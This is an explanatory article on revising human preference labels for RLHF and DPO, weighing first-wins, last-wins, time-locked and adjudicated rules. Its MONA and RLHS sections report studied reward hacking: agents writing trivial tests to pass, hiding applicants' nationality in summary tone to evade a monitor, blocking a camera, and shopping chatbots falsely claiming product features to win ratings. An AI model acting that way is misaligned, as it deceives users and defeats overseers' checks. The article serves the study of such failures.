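# Should human feedback labels be revisable after training has used them?

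## What a preference label is, and four rules for changing it

A preference label is a recorded human judgment of something an AI system wrote. Usually, a person called an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two answers and the mark make a preference pair. Companies that build chatbots collect tens of thousands of these pairs and train their models on them, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two they prefer.

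Some of these labels turn out to be wrong or become outdated. An annotator clicks the wrong button, the company rewrites its instructions, or someone checks a fact weeks later and finds that the winning answer was false. The developer then has to decide whether to change the label, who may change it and until when, and whether to retrain a model that has already learned from it. A revision is any change to a label after it is first recorded.

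### What a label contains

In *Lecture 2* of an online course on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives a typical pair of answers. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more, and the annotator picks it over the other, which mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff".

As Lambert points out in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both can be wrong. So an error in the chosen answer doesn't automatically make the label wrong, because the rejected one may have been worse.

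Real labels are usually more complicated than a single click. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people independently scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. It kept pairs that rounded to 0 in the public dataset but left them out when training its scoring models.

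That arithmetic already complicates revision. Suppose three people judged a pair and all gave −1. One of them later moves to +1. The average becomes −0.33, which rounds to 0, and the pair drops out of training altogether, although two of the three still prefer the same answer. A change from −3 to −2, on the other hand, may do nothing at all, since Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce graded scores to a plain "chosen" and "rejected" before training. (Meta's Llama 2 did use the strength of the preference. The Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains, Lambert reports.)

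### How a label enters a model

The standard route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by people. Annotators from a team of about 40 contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels. If an annotator later moves the top answer in that ranking to the bottom, eight of those labels flip.

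From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second language model that gives any answer a single number, with higher numbers for answers the annotators would probably prefer. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the annotator picks A; a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to shrinking this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

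loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The formula shows the effect of a wrong label. If the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points higher, a correct label pushes the two scores further apart with a weight of 0.12 (1 − 0.88), while a reversed label pushes them together with a weight of 0.88, about seven times as large. A wrong label therefore has the most weight where the model was confidently right. Other pairs will often outweigh it, and the record already contains plenty of honest disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

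The last step trains the policy, the model whose behaviour the developer actually wants to shape. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. For a given prompt, it maximises the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the model it started from. The second term is a fine for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its size. Without the fine, the policy would wander off to answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The 31,000 or so training prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here carried no human labels. What the annotators had said about pairs of answers reached the policy only through the reward model.

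Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective and notices that it has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is hopelessly expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But turn the equation around and the reward appears in terms of the policy:

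r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, and so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from the policy and the stored pairs:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

Each training step applies the label directly to the policy, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label.

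DPO takes little compute and is widely used. Lambert's *Lecture 6* lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a blend that includes it. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and adds that most modern DPO data records the judgments of a strong AI model instead of a person's.

### Stored answers and fresh ones

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff between how DPO and RLHF use human labels. DPO learns from real human choices, but only about answers already in the dataset. RLHF learns from answers the current policy has just produced ("on-policy" answers), but these are judged by a reward model that predicts what a human would say. As a DPO policy changes, the stored answers resemble its own writing less and less, so fitting them better may stop helping. RLHF can fail because the reward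 model predicts less accurately on answers unlike those it learned from.

Their experiment on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs from 2022, supports the first worry more than the second. DPO kept getting better at predicting human choices on unseen pairs, while its win rate against the starting model rose and then fell. In the RLHF run, reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested. Before its decline, though, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at a comparable distance from the starting model, which fits the idea that direct human labels have some value.

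*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes one hybrid, iterative DPO. The developer fits a preference model to the stored pairs, has the current policy write several answers to each prompt, uses the preference model to pick the best and worst, and runs DPO on those. In that paper's comparison, this consistently beat running DPO on the stored pairs. But it needs a judge throughout training, and if the judge is human, annotation costs can rise significantly, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025).

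This difference matters to someone who wants to correct a label. In DPO on stored pairs, the label corresponds to one identifiable training example, but if a reward model was used, the label slightly changed how that model scored many thousands of answers no annotator saw.

It may not be obvious which labels matter. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took its RLHF prompts from HH-RLHF but not the labels, and got every reward from an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The labels that shaped those rewards were in the data another team had used to train that model. Correcting a label in HH-RLHF would therefore not change the rewards unless that data included the same label.

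The reverse problem appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). There, human labels calibrate both the reward model used in training and an automated judge that compares finished models. A batch of bad labels could bias the training and the evaluation in the same direction, and the evaluation would then be unlikely to reveal the error.

### Three reasons to revise

The simplest reason to change a label is that the annotator meant A but the record has B, because of a misclick or a software bug that swapped the two answers. Correcting the label restores what the annotator thought at the time. Lambert describes a variant of DPO that deals with such errors without finding them. It assumes that each label is flipped with some fixed probability and softens the training target to match. This is reasonable for scattered misclicks but much less suitable for a bug that reversed every label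 from one afternoon.

A label made outdated by a new guideline was not a mistake when it was given. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions to annotators changed during the project as they better understood what they wanted to measure. While labelling the training data, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. An answer that gave a user the harmful thing they requested could win under the first instruction and lose under the second, even if the same annotator followed both carefully. A guideline change can also make thousands of labels outdated at once, without any annotator having changed their mind.

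Some annotators do change their minds, or learn something new. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners grading the output of a model that was supposed to extract well-known names from tweets. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. The paper's term for this is criteria drift. Several participants went back and changed grades. One of them twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

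A study of nine people giving thumbs up or down to single outputs can't show how often annotators of preference pairs would do the same. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that both subject experts and lay users adapted their criteria after reading outputs. It did not establish how much of this was a real change of standards and how much was a reaction to the particular texts. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift both during and after labelling, and that this instability is a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

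All three changes look identical in the database, where a field that held A now holds B. Unless the annotator has to give a reason for the change, nobody can later tell a corrected misclick from a new opinion. The right response depends on that reason. The annotator's original judgment is still the authority after a misclick, while a new guideline makes the developer's decision about what to reward the authority. When an annotator has sincerely held two views, there has to be some way to choose between them, and the rules below differ most in this case.

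### Changing the record does not change the model

A label is an entry in a file, and editing it does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. To apply the correction to the model, the developer has to train again, either from the beginning or by repeating part of the run from a saved checkpoint. Repeating a run because its labels have changed is called retroactive retraining. In RLHF, the developer has to retrain the reward model first and then use it to retrain the policy.

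Each training run uses a snapshot, the exact version of the labels at that moment. Later revisions change the record but not the snapshot. A developer who keeps using an old reward model can therefore keep training new policies on the influence of a label that someone corrected long ago. A correction made in time for the next reward model requires no extra work, because the next run will use it anyway.

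Teams often train on some labels while annotators are still producing others, so timing matters more than it would if they collected all the labels first. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model visibly improve by the fourth or fifth.

### The four rules

A revision rule determines which judgment counts as the current label. Four simple rules cover most of the options. No organised school defends any of them and their names are not standard terms, so the case for each has to draw on the arguments and designs of people who were mostly working on other problems.

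Under first-wins, the first recorded judgment stands. Under last-wins, the most recent judgment replaces all earlier ones. A time-locked label can be changed until a set date but not afterwards. An adjudicated label changes only when an independent reviewer rules on a proposed change, and the old label stays in force until then.

None of the four rules requires anyone to delete anything, and a developer can keep an audit trail of every judgment under all of them. They also don't replace the averaging that Wang and colleagues used, which combines several opinions into one label. The rules apply when somebody wants to change an opinion after the label exists.

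The differences are easiest to see with a single pair of answers. Suppose a user asks when a tax return is due. Answer A is concise but gives the wrong date, while Answer B rambles but gives the right one.

- Day 0: annotator 1 prefers A.
- Day 5: annotator 1 looks up the date and switches to B.
- Day 10: the correction period ends.
- Day 12: a training run reads the label.
- Day 20: annotator 2, who does not look up the date, prefers A.
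- Day 25: an independent reviewer checks both answers and rules for B.

Under adjudication, the switch on day 5 is only a proposal until the reviewer rules on it. Under last-wins, only annotators' judgments count, so the reviewer's ruling does not become the latest judgment.

| Rule | Label on day 12, when training reads it | Label on day 30 | Does the model match the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-wins | A | A | Yes |
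| Last-wins | B | A | No |
| Time-locked | B | B | Yes |
| Adjudicated | A | B | No |

Two rules leave the record different from the label the model was trained on. Under adjudication, the record is corrected after the model has trained on the wrong label, so the correction helps only if the developer retrains the model or a later training run uses the new label. Under last-wins, the model trained on the right label before a wrong one replaced it in the record, so a developer who noticed the mismatch on day 30 and retrained would teach the model the wrong preference.

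A match between model and record doesn't guarantee quality either. Under first-wins, the two agree on the answer with the wrong date. The time-locked rule gives the best result here, but partly by luck. If annotator 1 had looked up the date on day 11, the label would have stayed at A permanently. Training also had to start after the lock. A run on day 3 would have used A, and the record would have changed to B two days later.

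The rules don't take the actual tax deadline into account. If A had the right date and every judgment stayed the same, the table would not change, but time-locking would now be the rule that was wrong in both columns.

If the reviewer's ruling counted as the latest judgment, last-wins would return B on day 30 and there would be no mismatch. If the reviewer had ruled on day 11 instead of day 25, adjudication would have returned B both times, assuming nobody reopened the case after annotator 2 disagreed. How much an adjudicated record differs from the labels the model was trained on depends a good deal on how long proposals wait for review.

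## The case for never changing a label that training has used

Under first-wins, annotator 1's preference for the answer with the wrong tax deadline stays in force forever, even though the annotator took it back five days later. The benefits most likely to justify this are that other people can repeat an old training run, accuracy figures from different years stay comparable, and nobody gains anything by trying to influence a judgment afterwards.

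### Repeating an old run

Suppose a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, and its developer suspects one batch of labels. The developer can test this by retraining the model without that batch and comparing the two versions. But if annotators have changed 400 other labels since the first training run, and the new model's advice is safe, the developer can't tell whether removing the batch or changing the other labels fixed it.

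Training runs are hard to repeat even when the data is fixed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a Google DeepMind experiment. Heath fixed the random seeds and published every setting, but reports that the underlying software can still give different results from one run to the next. Heath confirmed the experiment's main figures from result files that the original team had released, without repeating the full training. That kind of check is only possible if nobody has edited the files since their release.

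Repeating a training run doesn't strictly require first-wins. A developer who saves a snapshot of the labels can repeat the run however often the current labels change. But under first-wins, nobody has to remember to save one. If every label has a date and none ever changes, the developer can use the dates to rebuild the snapshot, provided the run read every label recorded by the snapshot date.

The argument also does not justify freezing a label before training uses it. Annotator 1 switched on day 5 and the run began on day 12, so accepting the switch would not have made the run any less reproducible.

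### Comparing accuracy over time

Developers usually hold back some labelled pairs from training and measure how often a reward model agrees with them. Suppose a tenth of these labels are wrong at random, and a reward model picks the truly better answer 90% of the time. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The developer then corrects the wrong labels. Next year's reward model picks the better answer only 85% of the time, but it scores 85% on the corrected labels, which looks like a three-point improvement. On the original labels it would have scored 78%, a four-point decline.

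The developer could also avoid the mistake by scoring last year's model again on the corrected labels, if it has kept that model. The argument is strongest for public datasets, where dozens of other teams have published figures for models that nobody can run any more.

The Google DeepMind team whose experiment Heath reworked faced this choice with a public set of programming problems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report in *MONA* that many of its tests were incorrect and that some problems were too ambiguous for expert programmers to interpret. They built a new dataset of 1,149 problems from the original set. Scores on the original remain comparable with each other, but not with scores on the new dataset.

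Accuracy figures from a frozen set of labels can be comparable, but a team that relied on them alone could miss much of the damage that wrong labels do to a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for another, but accuracy did not fall correspondingly. Swapping half the labels leaves no information about preferences, and at that level the scores tracked answer length more closely than before.

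### Nothing left to influence

If people can edit the labels held back from training after they see a model's results, they can raise its score without improving the model. A first-wins rule, which always keeps the first label recorded, prevents this, but it also locks in whatever the earliest annotators preferred.

Training itself could also teach a model to exploit later judgments. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a method that addresses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In multi-step reward hacking, the model needs at least two steps to get the reward, and no single step is enough. For example, an agent might first tamper with a measurement and later collect a reward based on it. An overseer who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

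Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. In situation s_i, the agent learns to choose the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + expected value of [γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …]

Here r is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes everything in the brackets and puts an overseer's opinion in its place:

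r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look promising to the overseer. If the tampering later raises the reward, none of that increase is credited to the step that set it up.

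Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss revising labels, so the link to first-wins is an inference. Suppose an annotator rates an agent's plan for speeding up a company's deliveries as poor. A month later the delivery figures look excellent, and the annotator raises the rating. If the figures improved because the agent changed how the company calculates them, the revised label rewards the step that let the agent do this. Under first-wins, the plan keeps the rating it got before anyone saw the figures.

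*MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the MONA team, describes ordinary RLHF on single chatbot answers as short-sighted optimisation of human approval, since people rate each response separately. Letting annotators revise those ratings in light of later events, and then training on the revisions, would make the optimisation less short-sighted.

### What MONA prevented in three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where multi-step reward hacking was possible and easy to observe. In the main experiments, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback. The two methods differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

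In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended on the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. (The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise already too good at such problems to learn much.)

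After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had found the loophole. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Over ten random seeds, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

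In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

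The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent's performance did not, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah put its accuracy at the 70% achievable without nationality.

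The third, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a reward of 1, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect both rewards. Heath's reading of the released results from training with a neural network is that ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheating.

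The most important result for first-wins came from a variation on the loan task in which the researchers based the approval of each summary on an outcome. They gave the summary to a separate, frozen model, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as the approval. Hacking returned, and the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model towards the decision that nationality predicted. Preventing this required making the approval independent of the outcome, as well as cutting the agent off from its own later rewards.

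All three environments were designed to reward cheating, which limits what we can conclude from them about ordinary training. One of the team says in the online discussion *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* that they had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at the time.

### What MONA costs, and how much of first-wins it supports

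MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee, along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who rated it before seeing the rest of the game would probably have discouraged it. In theory, the size of the loss depends on the overseer's foresight. If approval is perfect, MONA finds the best possible policy, and if approval is based on how well an expert would do from each resulting position, it does at least as well as copying the expert.

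Real overseers are less reliable. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained on examples, and the best run showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This probably overstates the loss in performance, since Heath trained for 1,536 steps and the original used about a million. The short training also makes the absence of hacking less impressive, because the agent had learned too little to be very capable of cheating.

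Much current work on agents uses later results to evaluate earlier steps, whereas MONA discards that information. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods for deciding which earlier steps deserve credit for a final result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces one that re-estimates the value of each step in hindsight, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives the agent little to learn from.

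Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because, they argued, developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. The case for MONA has probably grown stronger since. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that exploits now involve more steps and are more complex. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still describe MONA's main benefit as removing the incentive for multi-step hacks even when the overseer could not detect them.

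But MONA is about rewards that come from later outcomes. Correcting a misclick adds no information about those outcomes, so MONA gives no reason to refuse the correction. The MONA team made a clerical error themselves in one loan experiment, where they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the agent got more reward for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, apparently because the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. Even so, nobody would argue that they should have kept the reversed sign in later runs because they had already trained with it.

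MONA also leaves the original judgment open to influence. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to get the overseer to approve the current step. A chatbot that gets a good label by flattering the annotator is hacking its reward in a single step. MONA does not prevent this, and first-wins would make the label permanent.

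MONA therefore supports a ban on one kind of revision, namely changing the rating of an earlier step because of how things later turned out. First-wins also bans many other revisions.

### Meta's unchangeable ratings

Meta applies a rule like first-wins in a large working system, though to a different kind of judgment. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or not helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, says "contributor ratings cannot be changed or removed". It also says "currently", so the rule may not be permanent.

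Meta gives no reason there, but the way it uses ratings suggests one. A note appears only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. Meta gives an example in a request to its Oversight Board, an outside body that advises on content policy. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football as helpful, while Maria rates all five as unhelpful. If all three later rate a sixth note as helpful, their agreement counts for more than agreement between Alex and Harshita alone.

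Now suppose Alex could change those five ratings to "not helpful". Alex and Harshita would then look like people who usually disagree, and their shared approval of the next note would carry more weight than it should. Freezing the ratings prevents this. However, Meta does not mention the freeze among its safeguards against coordinated abuse, so it may not exist to prevent manipulation.

Only the individual ratings are frozen. For two weeks after publication, a note can disappear and reappear as new ratings arrive, and then its status locks. A post's author can also request another review, in which different contributors rate the note. Meta can tolerate a mistaken rating because other ratings can outvote it. A preference pair often has one to five judgments, so a single mistake matters much more.

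### When the mistake is systematic

The main objection to first-wins is that it preserves errors. This may be tolerable when the errors are scattered. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on partly random labels. With 25% of the labels randomised, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80.4%, close to the result with clean labels. With 50% randomised, it was 75.7%.

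Errors that all point the same way may be worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when working conditions push annotators' judgments in a consistent direction, the reward model will probably learn the shift as if it were a real preference. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not help. The argument rests on how reward models work and is supported by results from other kinds of machine learning. There is some evidence against it, because the experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* also included systematically shifted ratings, and performance barely changed.

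The two findings are compatible if the shifts are of different kinds. Annotators who all rate too generously may still put the answers in the right order. The problem for first-wins is a shared preference for confident answers, including false ones, because annotators will then get the order wrong whenever the more confident answer is less accurate.

It also undermines the argument from comparability. In the earlier example, a tenth of the held-back labels are wrong, and a reward model that picks the better answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right, scores 82%. If every wrong label favours a confident false answer, a second model can learn that bias and agree with all the wrong labels and 90% of the right ones. It scores 91%, although it picks the better answer only 81% of the time. The worse model therefore scores higher on the frozen labels, and will do so every year.

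Never changing used labels may preserve many errors in public datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) classifies 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as noisy, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. Some of the noise in HH-RLHF is probably honest disagreement, which is more common on ambiguous prompts, and the 39% figure doesn't measure how much of the noise is systematic.

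A case at OpenAI shows how a systematic error in one model can carry over to later ones. A reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Rogero explains that OpenAI had used outputs from the affected models to fine-tune new ones. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered texts with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its goblin mentions went up again.

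The fault here was in an automated reward signal, not in human labels. But a frozen batch of biased labels could persist in a similar way, because every new reward model trained on the record would learn from them.

### Adding labels without overwriting old ones

Defenders of freezing used labels could argue that developers can still add new ones. If a batch turns out to be faulty, the developer leaves it unchanged, has annotators judge the same pairs again under better instructions, and includes both sets in the next training run. This keeps old runs repeatable while giving future models better data.

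This helps less than it may seem to. Suppose one old label wrongly prefers A, and k new labels prefer B. Write d for the reward model's score for B minus its score for A. The loss on this pair is then

−log σ(−d) − k log σ(d)

With k new labels, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = k / (k + 1), or d = log k. With one new label, d is 0 and the reward model scores the right and wrong answers equally. Reaching a 90% preference for B takes nine new labels. A real reward model also learns from similar pairs, so the numbers won't be exact, but the old label keeps shifting the model's preference toward the wrong answer as long as training includes it. If a software bug reversed 10,000 labels, the developer would need about 10,000 new ones just to cancel them out.

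The easier solution is to leave the faulty labels out of the next snapshot, much as OpenAI filtered its data. The old labels stay in the record, where anyone can inspect them or repeat the run that used them, but new models no longer learn from them. This policy is sensible, but it is no longer first-wins, because the first judgment is no longer the current label. The developer needs another rule for when a new judgment takes priority and who can decide that. The only part of the original position that remains is that nobody should alter the snapshot of a past run, and a developer can follow that principle under any of the four rules.

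## The case for letting the latest judgment replace earlier ones

When annotator 1 looked up the tax deadline on day 5 and switched from A to B, the second judgment was better because the annotator now knew the deadline. The case for last-wins is that later judgments are often better for reasons like this. People learn things after they label an answer, developers improve their guidelines, and what people want from a chatbot changes. A model trained today will answer questions for months or years, so its labels should reflect the most recent knowledge and wishes. Last-wins also lets a correction take effect immediately, without a reviewer.

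### What people find out after rating an answer

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how ratings change in everyday use. Eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate chatbot conversations on topics likely to lead to action, such as shopping or travel, and to rate them again when a related email arrived in their Gmail. The team collected both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

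Of the 40 changes to trust ratings, 32 were downward, as were 20 of the 23 changes to accuracy ratings. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy was no longer in force.

This is weak evidence of a general pattern. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five qualities tested, one such result could easily occur by chance. One participant said the repeated questions had drawn attention to how flattering the chatbot was, so being asked twice may have led some people to change their ratings. The team did not assume either rating was the correct one.

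### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to prefer later judgments. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot before the product arrives has to predict how good the product will be, based mostly on what the chatbot said. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

The paper separates two quantities. Let s be the true state of the world after the conversation, including what the product can do, and let U(s) be the benefit the user can expect from then on. Then

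foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from a world model's beliefs

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot says it does, and the buyer is now 90% sure, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A world model (a system that predicts what will happen), given the specifications, estimates the chance at 5%, so the hindsight value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by sounding more certain, but to raise the hindsight value it has to help the buyer make a better choice.

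There is also an argument for waiting longer. If γ is the discount on later rewards, and an evaluator has seen N steps of what happened afterwards, the comparison between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 at N = 0 and about 0.05 at N = 50. If each new judgment includes everything the earlier ones did plus more of the outcome, the latest is the best one to keep.

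### Three simulated advice services

Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate the consequences instead of waiting for real ones, and shows them to the evaluator before they give feedback. In the main experiments, one model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome and judged the service.

The three settings were a shop, a restaurant guide and an adviser on online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions, Italian restaurants or data science courses. For every conversation the team generated three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, but the customer could not see the features. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Some features were listed as "not specified", so an honest chatbot sometimes had to say it didn't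 know.

To produce a preference pair, the simulated customer talked to two chatbots and picked the one with the better service. The customer picked before learning how the purchase turned out in the immediate feedback setting, and after learning whether the chosen item met the requirement in the "partial hindsight" setting. The team collected 10,000 training and 1,000 validation examples for each setting, and kept another 1,200 for testing. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using both DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that they used with a reward model.

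They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and the resolution of a third, at $1,010, wasn't specified. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1 and buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the $1,010 set and said it had 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

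With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

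An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement, since no purchase scores below −1 and only unsuitable purchases score below 0. They were nearly all delighted with the service. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12 when the team replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, so the simulation did not have to be very good. Some of the honesty also carried over to other tasks. On the TrustLLM benchmark's hallucination tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback in the shop, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

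### What real shoppers thought

The outcomes and evaluators in training were all simulated. To check the model that simulated the evaluators, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios. The majority's preference matched the model's in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a majority vote hides the disagreement between individuals that a real set of labels would contain.

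In the main user study, 200 participants each shopped in one of ten scenarios with a chatbot trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
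| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned items) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In their first ratings, people barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one was giving much worse advice. The same people did distinguish them in their second ratings. Because both sets of ratings came from the same people, this is the paper's most direct support for last-wins. A developer who kept only the first ratings would have had a slight reason to pick the worse chatbot.

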